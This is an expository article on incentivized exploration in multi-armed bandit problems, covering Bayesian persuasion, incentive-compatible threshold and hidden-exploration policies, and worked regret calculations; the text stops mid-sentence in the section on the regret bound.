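# Persuading short-sighted people through selective disclosure in bandit problems

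## The problem: the algorithm learns, but people choose

Incentivized exploration is a problem in economics and computer science in which an algorithm must learn which of several actions is best but cannot take any of them itself. People arrive one after another, and each takes one action, caring only about the reward from it. The algorithm observes every outcome, but it can influence people only through the information it gives each of them before they choose. The subject goes back to Kremer, Mansour and Perry's *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (2014) and to work that Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner began at about the same time. A platform can instead pay people to take actions they would otherwise avoid, an approach that Peter Frazier and colleagues studied in 2014.

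Kremer and colleagues had in mind cases such as Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. The app has no fresh data on a road that none of its users is driving. Its president has said that Waze sometimes sends a driver down a route because it lacks information about that route. The data from that driver's phone helps later drivers, but the driver may arrive late. Waze cannot force drivers to take a route, and if they came to suspect that it often used them to gather data, they would stop following its directions.

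Restaurant guides have the same problem. A new restaurant with two lukewarm reviews might be the best in town, but diners who read those reviews choose places that look better, so nobody writes a third. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) gives medical trials as another example, since each patient would like the treatment that looks best so far and would like other patients to test the rest.

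### The protocol

The standard model strips these cases down to K actions and T people. Round t runs as follows:

1. The algorithm sends a message to person t.
2. Person t arrives for the first time, reads the message and chooses one of the K actions.
3. The person receives a reward between 0 and 1 and leaves for good.
4. The algorithm records the action and the reward. The other people see neither.

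Only the chosen action yields information. If a driver takes the coast road, nobody learns how long the inland road would have taken, so somebody has to try it. Much depends on the assumption that a new person arrives every round, which a later section examines.

Each action a has a fixed average reward μ(a), which nobody knows at the start. Individual rewards may vary around that average, as the quality of a restaurant's meals does, or equal it every time. The algorithm and the people share a prior, a probability distribution over the possible average rewards. Bayes' rule combines the prior with evidence to give a posterior. For example, if the prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and seven of ten trials succeed, the posterior expectation of the rate is (1 + 7)/(2 + 10), or about 0.67.

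People also know their place in the queue and the disclosure policy, the rule that turns what the algorithm knows into a message. The algorithm fixes this rule before the first person arrives and cannot depart from it later. Mansour and colleagues consider it harmless to assume that people know their place, because a policy that works on them also works on people who have only a vague idea of their place. They treat two other assumptions as real ones, though standard in economics, namely that people trust the algorithm to keep to its policy and that they can reason by Bayes' rule.

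People here are "short-sighted", or "myopic", in that they choose the action with the highest expected reward given the message and put no weight on what later people might learn from the result. This need not be a character flaw. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, observes that even people who look ahead somewhat would rather read about the results of other people's experiments than experiment themselves.

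*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives a small example that later sections will reuse. There are two actions, each with a fixed but unknown reward, so trying an action once reveals its reward for every later trial. The prior for action 1's reward is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Action 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are initially 0.5 and 0.4, so the first person takes action 1 whatever the algorithm tells them, because the algorithm does not yet have any information that they lack.

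### What an algorithm could achieve by itself

If people did as the algorithm told them, the algorithm would face a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payouts, which is why the literature calls actions "arms". In every round, the algorithm must balance exploration, which is trying an action to learn about it, against exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far.

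The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost compared with taking the best action every time. Write μ* for the average reward of the best action and a(t) for the action taken in round t. The regret over T rounds is then

R(T) = T · μ* − E[ μ(a(1)) + μ(a(2)) + … + μ(a(T)) ].

This formula gives the regret for one set of average rewards. Averaging it over the prior gives the Bayesian regret. How regret grows with T matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the loss per person never shrinks, and the system has in effect stopped learning while still making mistakes. If it grows more slowly, the loss per person falls towards zero.

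Good bandit algorithms achieve the second kind of growth. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) analyses a simple one that tries the actions in rotation and drops any action once the data show, with high confidence, that another is better. After n trials, the observed average of an action lies within roughly √(log T / n) of the truth. The algorithm therefore tries an action that falls short of the best by Δ about (log T)/Δ² times before dropping it. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the action adds about (log T)/Δ in all. If the best action leads every other by at least Δ, the total regret is at most about (K/Δ) log T.

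That bound becomes useless when Δ is tiny, but a wrong choice then loses little reward. Balancing the two effects gives a regret of about √(KT log T) whatever the average rewards are. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2025), in *Achieving Adaptivity and Optimality for Multi-armed Bandits using Exponential Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling*, review the known limits. More refined algorithms remove the logarithm and reach √(KT) up to a constant factor, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. This limit arises when, for example, one action has an average reward of 0.5 and another has an average slightly above or below that. Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/Δ² rounds, and until then any algorithm risks losing Δ per round. If Δ is near 1/√T, the uncertainty lasts for the whole run and leads to a regret of about √T. For a fixed gap, logarithmic growth in regret is also unavoidable for any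 algorithm that performs tolerably across all cases.

Ignoring constants, the worst-case regret for two actions and 10,000 rounds is about 141, or 0.014 per round. Over a million rounds, it falls to about 0.0014 per round.

The running example has no noise, so an algorithm in full control would do better still. It could find the best action in one trial by starting with action 2. If action 2 pays 1, nothing can beat it, and if it pays 0, action 1 is better. The best action pays 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average and the first round pays 0.4 on average, so the total expected regret is 0.3 no matter how many rounds follow. But a first person who is free to choose would refuse to try action 2, because its average payoff of 0.4 is less than the 0.5 they expect from action 1.

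### Advice that people have reason to follow

A recommendation is incentive-compatible when the person who receives it expects to do at least as well by following it as by taking any other action. The expectation has to take in everything the recommendation itself gives away. In symbols, whenever the policy recommends action a to person t,

E[ μ(a) | person t is told a ] ≥ E[ μ(b) | person t is told a ] for every other action b,

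on the assumption that everyone before person t followed their own recommendation. Papers call such a policy Bayesian incentive-compatible, or BIC. Mansour and colleagues point out that this asks for more than a guarantee that nobody loses by listening. With three actions, a person told to take action 3 might infer that action 1 has turned out badly and that action 2 is now the best bet. Action 3 might still beat what they would have done without advice, but they would not take it, and the recommendation fails the test.

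In this model, an algorithm that only recommends actions can achieve everything it could by sending charts, reviews and statistics. It can replace each message in any disclosure policy with the name of the action that the person would have chosen after reading it, and the person will still choose that action. For example, someone who would have picked action 2 after any of five different messages will also pick it on learning only that one of the five applied. Economists call this argument the revelation principle. It requires the algorithm to predict how each person would respond to each message, which the shared prior makes possible here.

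An incentive-compatible policy is therefore a bandit algorithm under an extra constraint, and its regret is directly comparable with the rates above.

### Why showing everything fails

One policy is full disclosure, which shows every person the complete record of past actions and rewards. It is honest and easy to run, and it gives each person the best basis for their own decision. However, Kremer and colleagues call it naive to think that perfect information sharing leads to the best outcome, because the system's users also produce the information it shares.

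In the running example, the first person takes action 1, and everyone afterwards can see its reward, r. The second person compares r with 0.4, the expected reward of the untried action. If r is below 0.4, they try action 2, and from then on the record contains both rewards and everybody takes the better action. If r is above 0.4, they take action 1 again. That adds nothing to the record, so everyone after them faces the same comparison and makes the same choice. Since r is uniform between 0 and 1, there is a 0.6 probability that nobody ever tries action 2.

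The loss is easy to compute. From the third person on, people lose something only when r exceeds 0.4 and action 2 would have paid 1, in which case each of them forgoes 1 − r. Given that r lies between 0.4 and 1, the average of 1 − r is 0.3. The expected loss per round is therefore

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072.

The first two people lose 0.2 and 0.12 on average. Over a thousand rounds, the expected regret is about 72, compared with 0.3 for an algorithm that chose the actions itself. If the algorithm told people nothing, the regret would rise to about 200, because every person would take action 1 and lose 0.2 on average. Telling people only part of the record is meant to close the gap between 72 and 0.3.

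Slivkins shows that the problem in this example is general, using a theorem he credits to Mark Sellke. Suppose two actions have expected rewards m₁ > m₂ under the prior. Then under full disclosure, the probability that nobody ever tries action 2 is at least m₁ − m₂. This holds for any number of rounds, for noisy or fixed rewards, and even when the two actions' rewards are correlated under the prior, so that trying one gives information about the other.

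The proof tracks Z, the expected lead of action 1 over action 2 given the record so far. Z starts at m₁ − m₂, and a person tries action 2 only once Z has dropped below zero. New results push Z up or down, but the average of its possible next values always equals its current value, because people would already have built any foreseeable drift into their estimate. A process with this property is a martingale, and the optional stopping theorem extends the property to a well-defined stopping moment. If the process stops when somebody first tries action 2, or at the end if nobody does, the average of Z at that moment is still m₁ − m₂.

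In histories where somebody tries action 2, Z is negative at the moment of stopping, so these histories lower the average. The histories in which nobody tries action 2 must therefore contribute at least m₁ − m₂ to the average. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z cannot exceed 1, so the probability that nobody tries action 2 must be at least m₁ − m₂.

In the running example, Z starts at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. With probability 0.4, the first reward is below 0.4 and averages 0.2, so Z averages −0.2 and contributes −0.08. With probability 0.6, the reward is above 0.4 and averages 0.7, so Z averages 0.3 and contributes 0.18. The two contributions add up to 0.1, as the theorem requires. The bound guarantees only that action 2 goes untried with probability at least 0.1, while the true probability is 0.6. The bound is lower because the proof drops the negative part and allows Z to be as large as 1.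 When the two prior means are equal, the bound is zero and gives no information.

Never trying an action does harm only if that action was the better one. Slivkins deals with this condition by assuming independent priors, under which results from action 1 give no information about action 2. People are then just as likely to neglect action 2 when it is excellent as when it is poor. If the prior for each action also gives positive density to every value between 0 and 1, full disclosure has a Bayesian regret of at least a constant times T, where the constant depends on the prior. For the running example, a more explicit version of the result guarantees a loss of at least 0.0005 per round, which is less than a hundredth of the true loss of 0.072. The theorems therefore show that the loss is permanent, but its size has to be worked out case by case.

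When rewards are noisy, people may also fail by trying the better action, getting poor results by chance and abandoning it. In the textbook case, rewards are 0 or 1, each action has one past result, and people choose the action with the higher average. If the better action happened to return 0 and the worse one 1, the worse action's average will always stay above 0, so nobody tries the better one again. Larger samples make this less likely but still possible. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the finding to problems in which the rewards of different actions are related in a known way. It proves that for some of these structures, people get stuck on an inferior "decoy" action with a probability that does not shrink over time.

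People who choose several times have a reason to experiment early, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that this may not be enough under full disclosure. In its model, there are two actions with rewards of 0 or 1. Each person makes a fixed number of choices in a row, plans them optimally, and can sit out a round to avoid the small cost of acting. Bayesian regret under full disclosure still grows in proportion to time for any fixed number of choices per person, whether people care about the sum of their rewards, the best of them or the worst. Someone with ten choices can gain at most ten rounds' worth from a discovery, so they still avoid an action with a bad enough record, and the next person sees that same record.

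Full disclosure succeeds in some settings. In one case that Banihashem and colleagues mention, two actions give fixed rewards, each person chooses twice, and only the better of the two rewards counts. The first person then loses nothing by trying both actions, which reveals both rewards to everyone who follows. Differences between people matter more in practice. If people's circumstances vary enough, and rewards depend on those circumstances in a simple (linear) way, some people will prefer the action that others neglect, and their results will inform everyone else about it. Mansour and colleagues call the assumptions behind these positive results fairly strong. Full disclosure can also keep regret below linear growth when a very large number of actions are nearly optimal, since people who settle too early are then likely to have settled on a good one.

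## Persuasion when each action's reward is fixed

A person who hears only "take action 2" doesn't know the reason for the advice. Action 1 may have turned out badly, in which case the advice is good for them, or the algorithm may be using them to test action 2 for the benefit of others. Selective disclosure mixes these cases so that following the advice is still worthwhile on average. The mathematics is simplest when there is only one person to persuade and each action always gives the same unknown reward, because one trial then reveals it.

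### Persuading one person once

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate the one-person problem with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law, the prosecutor must report whatever an investigation finds, but can choose which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses.

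Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time, while the prosecutor's best investigation leads to a conviction 60% of the time. It incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the probability of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants with such a result are guilty. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, but still has no better option than to convict.

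Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor in only one way: the judge's posterior beliefs must average out to the prior. Here the posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some rule for choosing messages produces it. To give the receiver belief b with probability w, the sender sends the matching message in state s with probability

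w × b(s) / prior(s),

where b(s) and prior(s) are the probabilities that the new belief and the prior assign to state s. For an innocent defendant and the incriminating result, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The sender must then decide how to spread the receiver's beliefs around the prior. The prosecutor loses nothing when the judge becomes surer of innocence, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. Pushing some beliefs down to 0 leaves as much probability as possible for 0.5, the lowest belief at which the judge convicts. If the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, so that a rise in the belief helps the sender less than an equal fall hurts, the sender does best to disclose nothing, while full disclosure is best if the payoff is convex.

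### Why a bare recommendation is enough

The prosecutor's investigation has two possible results, one for each verdict, and a more detailed report would not secure more convictions. This is another instance of the revelation principle, which also applies to an algorithm that advises a sequence of people. The following steps show why people still comply when the algorithm replaces all the messages that lead to the same action with the name of that action.

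1. After any original message m that leads the person to take action a, they expect a to pay at least as much as any other action b. In symbols, E[ μ(a) − μ(b) | m ] ≥ 0.
2. Someone who hears only "take action a" knows that the original message was one from this group, but not which one. The lead they expect for a over b is the average of the leads in step 1, weighted by how likely each message is within the group.
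3. An average of numbers that are all zero or more is itself zero or more, so the person takes action a.
4. The algorithm therefore records the same result as under the original policy, and the argument applies again to the next person.

Averaging also lets the algorithm recommend an action in some cases where a person with full information would refuse it. Suppose two equally likely messages would lead a person to expect action 2 to beat action 1 by 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The algorithm can then also recommend action 2 in a third, equally likely case where it trails by 0.4 on average, because its average lead across the three cases is still (0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.

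### The best chance of getting action 2 tried

Slivkins works out how much an algorithm can influence a single person through selective disclosure. The first person has taken action 1, and the algorithm has seen its reward, which is either a low value v_L or a high value v_H. The two actions have prior mean rewards m1 and m2, where v_L < m2 < m1 < v_H. The reward from action 1 carries no information about action 2, so the second person will take action 2 if the message lowers their estimate of action 1's reward to m2 or less.

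Two recommendations are enough. Let q be the probability that the algorithm recommends action 2. Let x be the person's estimate of action 1 after that recommendation and y their estimate after the opposite one. The estimates must average to the prior mean, so

q·x + (1 − q)·y = m1, which gives q = (y − m1)/(y − x).

Raising either x or y raises q, so the algorithm should make both as high as it can. If x exceeded m2, the person would refuse to take action 2, and y cannot exceed v_H. The best achievable probability is therefore

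(v_H − m1)/(v_H − m2).

If action 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and m2 is 0.4, the formula gives 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Under full disclosure, the second person would try action 2 only after seeing that action 1 had paid 0, which happens with probability 0.5. To reach 0.83, the algorithm recommends action 2 every time action 1 has paid 0 and two-thirds of the time when it has paid 1. Someone who receives this recommendation thinks action 1 pays 1 with probability (1/3)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4, which makes the two actions equally attractive.

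This policy maximises the chance of a test, not the total reward. If rewards cannot exceed 1, any test is wasted once action 1 has yielded a reward of 1. An algorithm that serves a long line of people has to decide which outcomes of action 1 justify a test and which person should carry it out.

### Thresholds for a sequence of people

Kremer and colleagues found the optimal policy for two actions with fixed, independent rewards. The first person takes action 1, which has the higher prior mean, and reveals its reward r. Once somebody has also tried action 2, the algorithm should recommend the better action to everyone else, which is also what those people want. The only remaining choice is who should test action 2 for each possible value of r.

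The algorithm uses a rising series of thresholds i₂, i₃, i₄, and so on. The second person tests action 2 if r is at most i₂, the third tests it if r is between i₂ and i₃, and each later person tests it if r falls in the next interval. The incentive constraint determines all the thresholds. When the second person hears "take action 2", they learn only that r is at most i₂. They comply if the average of r over that range is at most m2, so the algorithm sets i₂ so that this average equals m2.

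For the third person, the same recommendation has two possible explanations. The second person may have tested action 2 and found it better, or r may lie in the third person's own slice. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two unknown rewards. Person t follows the recommendation if the expected gain from informed advice covers the expected loss from being the tester:

E[ R₂ − R₁ ; R₁ ≤ iₜ₋₁ and R₂ > R₁ ] ≥ E[ R₁ − m2 ; iₜ₋₁ < R₁ ≤ iₜ ].

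Each side is the probability of the event after the semicolon multiplied by the average amount at stake when that event occurs. The gain grows with each person because the algorithm has tested action 2 over a larger range of r. Each person will therefore accept a larger expected loss than the one before.

Kremer and colleagues illustrate this with an action 1 whose reward is uniform between −1 and 5 and an action 2 whose reward is uniform between −5 and 5, so the prior means are 2 and 0. Under full disclosure, people try action 2 only if r is negative. The conditions above put the second person's threshold at 1, and the next three at about 2.46, 3.57 and 4.45. The sixth person can cover everything that remains. The expected loss that a tester accepts rises from 0.42 for the third person to 0.59 for the fifth. (The paper prints 3.23 as the third person's threshold, but that value does not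 satisfy its own equation.)

The algorithm tests action 2 at the lowest values of r first, for two reasons. A tester gives up r − m2 on average, so the loss is smaller at low values and the algorithm can run more tests before reaching the loss that a person will accept. Action 2 is also most likely to beat low values. The proof starts with any policy in which an earlier person tests at some high values and a later person tests at some lower ones, then swaps two batches of these values with the same expected loss. The earlier person is as willing to test as before, nobody else is worse off, and total reward rises.

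An example from Chakarov and colleagues shows how much the order matters. Action 1's reward, r, is uniform between 0 and 1, and action 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Suppose the algorithm sends the second person to action 2 whenever r is below 0.1, and otherwise with a probability that does not depend on r. That probability can be at most 1/81, so the overall chance of a test is at most about 0.11. Sending the second person to action 2 only when r is below 0.2 satisfies the same constraint and gives a chance of 0.2.

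No policy can get people to try action 2 if action 1's reward is certain to be at least m2. For example, if action 1's reward were uniform between 0.45 and 0.55 and action 2's mean reward were 0.4, people would expect to do worse by following any recommendation to take an untested action 2, so nobody would be the first to take it.

Otherwise, the number of people who might have to test is limited, however long the line. The expected loss from testing over the whole range of r is m1 − m2. The second person's range contributes zero, so the later testers' ranges must account for all of it. Each later tester, except perhaps the last, accepts at least as much expected loss as the third person. In the example with prior means of 2 and 0, the third person accepts 0.42, so at most five people are needed after the second (2/0.42, rounded up), and four are enough. Total regret is therefore bounded,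 and the average loss per person falls in proportion to 1/T.

### The running example in full

In the running example, action 1's reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and action 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Chakarov and colleagues note that a policy adapted from Kremer and colleagues tests both actions within three rounds.

The first person takes action 1 and reveals its reward, r. The algorithm then recommends action 2 to the second person if r is at most 0.8. The average of r over that range is 0.4, which equals the average reward of action 2, so the second person has no reason to refuse. The second person therefore tries action 2 with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure.

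If r was above 0.8, the second person took action 1 and action 2 is still untested. The algorithm would like the third person to test it in all of these cases. When the third person hears "take action 2", there are two possibilities:

- The second person tested action 2 and it paid 1. This has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The third person then gains 1 − r by following the advice, which averages 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192.
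- Action 1 paid more than 0.8 and the third person is the tester. This has a probability of 0.2. The person gives up r − 0.4, which averages 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The gain exceeds the loss, so the third person follows a recommendation to take action 2. After hearing it, they expect a reward of about 0.77 from action 2 and 0.59 from action 1. Following a recommendation to take action 1 is also in their interest, because the algorithm gives it to the third person only when action 2 has yielded 0. From the fourth person on, the algorithm has data on both rewards.

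| Person | Takes action 2 when | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | r is at most 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | r is at most 0.8 and action 2 paid 1, or r is above 0.8 | 0.592 | 0.108 |
| 4 onwards | action 2 paid 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The total regret is 0.508, whether four people follow or a million. It would be 0.3 for an algorithm in full control and about 72 over a thousand rounds under full disclosure. The second and third people would lose less under full disclosure (0.12 and 0.072), but this policy has the lower total regret once there are at least five people.

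The second person expects 0.5, the same as if they had ignored the algorithm and taken action 1, because the algorithm has used the whole value of its information to get action 2 tested. The policy depends on the algorithm keeping to its announced threshold. If the second person suspected it of recommending action 2 at every value of r, they would learn nothing from the recommendation and would take action 1.

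When the number of people is small and known, the optimal policy skips some tests. If action 1 has given a reward r of 0.99, the tester loses 0.59 on average, while each later person has only a 0.4 chance of gaining 0.01. Kremer and colleagues add a cut-off for r where the tester's expected loss equals the total expected gain to everyone still to come. With ten people, the third person should test only if r is below about 0.84. With a thousand, the cut-off is 0.9985 and reduces total regret by less than 0.001.

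People who do not know their place in the queue are easier to persuade. Suppose each of ten people thinks every place equally likely, and the algorithm follows the plan it would use if it controlled everyone's choices. It sends the first person to action 2 and everyone else to the better action. Someone told to take action 2 might be the first person, but it is more likely that action 2 has already paid 1. They expect about 0.87 from it, compared with 0.5 from action 1, so they comply, and the total regret is 0.3.

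Kremer and colleagues prove a version of this for people who know roughly where they come in the order, such as drivers who know only whether they are before, during or after the rush hour. Only the first person in each of these blocks of time ever tests. Merging blocks makes the optimal policy more efficient, but it also gives people a reason to spend effort finding out their exact place.

### Ties

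The second person in the running example is indifferent between the two actions, and so is the judge who convicts at a probability of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver settles ties in the sender's favour. Slivkins assumes that people settle them in favour of action 1, so an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the probability of 0.83 in his example but cannot reach it.

The difference is usually tiny. If the algorithm in the running example lowers the second person's threshold from 0.8 to 0.79, that person expects a reward of 0.395 from action 1 and strictly prefers action 2. The third person still has ample reason to test in the remaining cases, and total regret rises from 0.508 to about 0.509.

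In some ties, the algorithm has nothing it can adjust. In another example from Chakarov and colleagues, action 1 always pays 0.5, and action 2's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5, and taking action 1 teaches the algorithm nothing it could use to persuade anyone. If the first person follows a recommendation to take action 2, the algorithm learns that action's reward and the problem is solved after one round. But if everyone settles ties in favour of action 1, nobody ever tries action 2, and the expected loss is 0.125 in every round.

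### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the algorithm must choose the order in which to test them as well as who tests each one, and a person who distrusts a recommendation has several alternatives. Cohen and Mansour (2018), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, found an optimal policy for any number of actions under restrictive conditions. Rewards must be fixed, independent, and between −1 and 1. For the action with the highest prior mean, the possible rewards must be −1, 0 and 1, or the prior must be continuous over the whole range. Every other action must have a reward of either −1 or 1. There must also be enough people for the algorithm to finish testing.

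If every action's reward were either −1 or 1, the problem would be trivial, because even under full disclosure people would try the actions in order of prior mean until one yielded 1. A conflict arises when action 1 yields 0 and the other actions have negative prior means, because people would then keep choosing action 1 instead of trying the others.

Suppose action 1 pays −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.25, and action 3 pays 1 with probability 0.2. When the second person hears "take action 2", they gain 0.5 on average by switching if action 1 paid −1, and lose 0.5 on average if it paid 0. Action 1 pays −1 with probability 0.3, so the algorithm can also recommend action 2 when action 1 paid 0, with a total probability of 0.3. This covers three-quarters of the cases where action 1 pays 0, and the third person can test action 2 in the remaining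 quarter. If action 2 pays −1, a similar calculation allows the third person to test action 3 half of the time and the fourth person to test it the other half.

Drawing the testers independently would cause trouble, because the third person might have to test both actions, or might have to test action 3 before anyone had tried action 2. Cohen and Mansour's policy avoids this by drawing a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start and using it for every choice of tester. In this example, when action 1 has paid 0, it works as follows:

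| Random number | Tests action 2 | Tests action 3, if action 2 paid −1 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | person 2 | person 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | person 2 | person 4 |
| above 0.75 | person 3 | person 4 |

Each person tests at most one action, and action 2 is always tested before action 3. Cohen and Mansour prove that this order, from the highest prior mean to the lowest, is optimal in general under their conditions. At every point in the line, a given action's reward is at least as likely to have been observed under their policy as under any other incentive-compatible policy. Their policy therefore finishes testing soonest, and it also maximises total reward once the line is long enough, which in this example means eight people. When action 1 has a continuous prior, the algorithm doesn't need a random number to choose the testers, because it can compare action 1's reward with a separate set of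 thresholds for each other action.

Restricting payoffs to −1 and 1 keeps the incentives simple. Any tested action is then either the best or the worst possible, so a person needs to compare a recommended action only with action 1. If the other actions could take values in between, a person told to take action 3 might prefer action 2. Cohen and Mansour left that case open, along with the case of random rewards, even for actions that succeed or fail with an unknown probability.

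## Random rewards: hiding exploration among honest advice

The threshold policies need only one trial of each action. When rewards vary from draw to draw, a single good meal is weak evidence about a restaurant. The algorithm must therefore send people to the worse-looking action many times and judge from noisy results when to stop.

Bimpikis and Papanastasiou's *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms* describes a policy that Kremer and colleagues also proposed for random rewards. It splits the T people into blocks of about T^(2/3) · log T and gives everyone in a block the same recommendation. The first block takes action 1. The policy then treats that block's average reward as a fixed reward and uses thresholds to decide which later block tests action 2. With a million people, each block has about 138,000 members. Regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that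 is 10,000 for a million people, compared with 1,000 for good bandit algorithms, whose regret grows as √T.

The policy sets the length of each test in advance, so people keep taking a bad action long after the results have shown it to be bad. Mansour and colleagues note that no algorithm with a fixed schedule can beat T^(2/3) regret in the worst case. Their own method uses an ordinary bandit algorithm, which chooses tests based on earlier results.

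### Mixing exploration into the advice

The method is called hidden exploration. Slivkins gives a simple version for two actions, where action 1 has the higher prior mean:

1. Recommend action 1 to the first N0 people. They have no reason to refuse, because the recommendation tells them nothing new.
2. For each later person, explore with probability ε. Ask a bandit algorithm, chosen beforehand, for its next action, recommend that action, and pass the reward back to the bandit algorithm.
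3. Otherwise, exploit. Recommend the action with the higher expected reward, given the results from the first N0 rounds and from all exploration rounds so far.

The person sees only the recommended action, not which step produced it. The bandit algorithm receives results only from its own rounds, so it runs exactly as it would alone, but more slowly. The method doesn't depend on the algorithm's inner workings, so computer scientists call it a black-box reduction.

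### Why people follow the recommendations

Let G be the posterior advantage of action 2, meaning the expected value of μ(2) − μ(1) given the data that the algorithm uses in step 3. People cannot see G, but they can work out how likely each value is. Slivkins proves that they will follow every recommendation if

ε < ⅓ · E[G; G > 0].

As before, the right-hand side is the probability that G is positive times its average when positive. It measures what honest advice is worth to someone who would otherwise take action 1, since they gain G whenever the data favour action 2. The proof compares this gain with the harm exploration can cause. In what follows, V denotes E[G; G > 0], W denotes E[−G; G < 0], and m1 and m2 denote the prior means.

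1. The recommendation depends only on the algorithm's data and on random draws unrelated to the rewards. A person told to take action 2 therefore expects it to lead by the average of G over all the cases in which they would hear that advice. They comply if E[G; told to take action 2] is positive.
2. In exploitation rounds, people hear "take action 2" exactly when G is positive. These rounds contribute (1 − ε)V.
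3. In exploration rounds, the bandit algorithm could choose action 2 in any set of cases. The worst set for the person is the one where G is negative, so these rounds contribute at least −εW.
4. The average of G over all cases is m2 − m1, the difference between the prior means. Hence V − W = m2 − m1, or W = V + m1 − m2.
5. The total is at least (1 − ε)V − ε(V + m1 − m2), which is positive whenever V > ε(2V + m1 − m2).
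6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither V nor m1 − m2 can exceed 1, and the bracket is at most 3. Any ε below V/3 is therefore small enough.

Advice to take action 1 needs no separate check. Action 2's prior mean is no higher than action 1's, so its expected reward, averaged over both recommendations, is no higher either. If action 2 has the higher expected reward when the algorithm recommends it, it must therefore have the lower one when the algorithm recommends action 1.

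### How much exploration people will accept

In a noisy version of the running example, action 1 pays 0 or 1 at random, with an unknown success rate that is uniform between 0 and 1. Action 2 still has a prior mean of 0.4, and its prior is independent of action 1's. After many initial samples, the algorithm can estimate action 1's success rate almost exactly, so G is close to 0.4 − μ(1). This difference is positive with probability 0.4 and averages 0.2 when positive, so V is 0.08.

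The simple condition gives a limit of 0.08/3, or about 0.027. The inequality in step 5 becomes 0.08 > 0.26ε, which gives a limit of about 0.31. Bayes' rule gives the corresponding limits for fewer initial samples.

| Initial samples of action 1 | V | Limit on ε, simple condition | Limit on ε, inequality in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.026 | 0.31 |
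| very many | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.31 |

The simple condition would have the algorithm explore about once in 37 rounds, when it could safely explore almost once in three (a probability of 0.31). The whole difference comes from step 6, which replaces 0.26 with 3. The bound of 3 is valid but loose, because the bracket equals V + W, the average absolute value of G, which can never exceed 1. Even the 0.31 limit allows for the worst case, a bandit algorithm that picks action 2 only when it looks worse. If the exploration rounds always tested action 2, some of the tests would fall in cases where action 2 looked better anyway, and the limit would be 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

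Such bounds show that a suitable ε exists and that it depends on V, but they are of little help in choosing ε in practice. A huge constant in a theorem also does not by itself show that incentives greatly slow exploration. Anyone who knows the prior well enough to calculate V can use the inequality in step 5 instead, with no extra work.

The example also shows that exploration need not be rare. Suppose ε is 0.3 and exploration always tests action 2. A person then hears "take action 2" with probability 0.58, made up of 0.28 from exploitation and 0.3 from exploration, so the adviser is slightly more likely than not to be exploring. The person still complies, because the expected gain of 0.08 exceeds the expected loss of 0.054. The gain comes from the 40% of all cases in which the data favour action 2 and the person gains 0.2 on average by taking it. The loss comes from the 18% in which the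 adviser recommends action 2 although the data favour action 1, and the person loses 0.3 on average by complying.

### Why the condition keeps holding

Slivkins shows that the algorithm needs to check its choice of ε only once, at round N0 + 1, even though each person faces a different stock of data. Later rounds don't need another check because V never falls as data accumulate.

Let G be the advantage of action 2 on today's data and G′ its advantage on tomorrow's, which include today's. Given today's data, the average of the possible values of G′ is G, which is the martingale property from the argument about full disclosure. Therefore

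E[G; G > 0] = E[G′; G > 0] ≤ E[G′; G′ > 0].

The middle expression sums action 2's advantage tomorrow over the cases where action 2 looked better today. By tomorrow, the advantage may be negative in some of those cases and positive in some of the others. The total is largest when it includes exactly the cases where tomorrow's advantage is positive. Advice based on more data is therefore worth at least as much as advice based on less, so it can hide at least as much exploration.

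The argument requires that people learn about earlier rounds only from the recommendation they receive. Mansour and colleagues point out that if the algorithm periodically announced its findings, it would lose some of the advantage that makes its later advice persuasive, and might have to explore less often.

### The regret bound

Let N be the number of exploration rounds after the first N0. It averages ε(T − N0). Slivkins bounds the Bayesian regret of the whole procedure by

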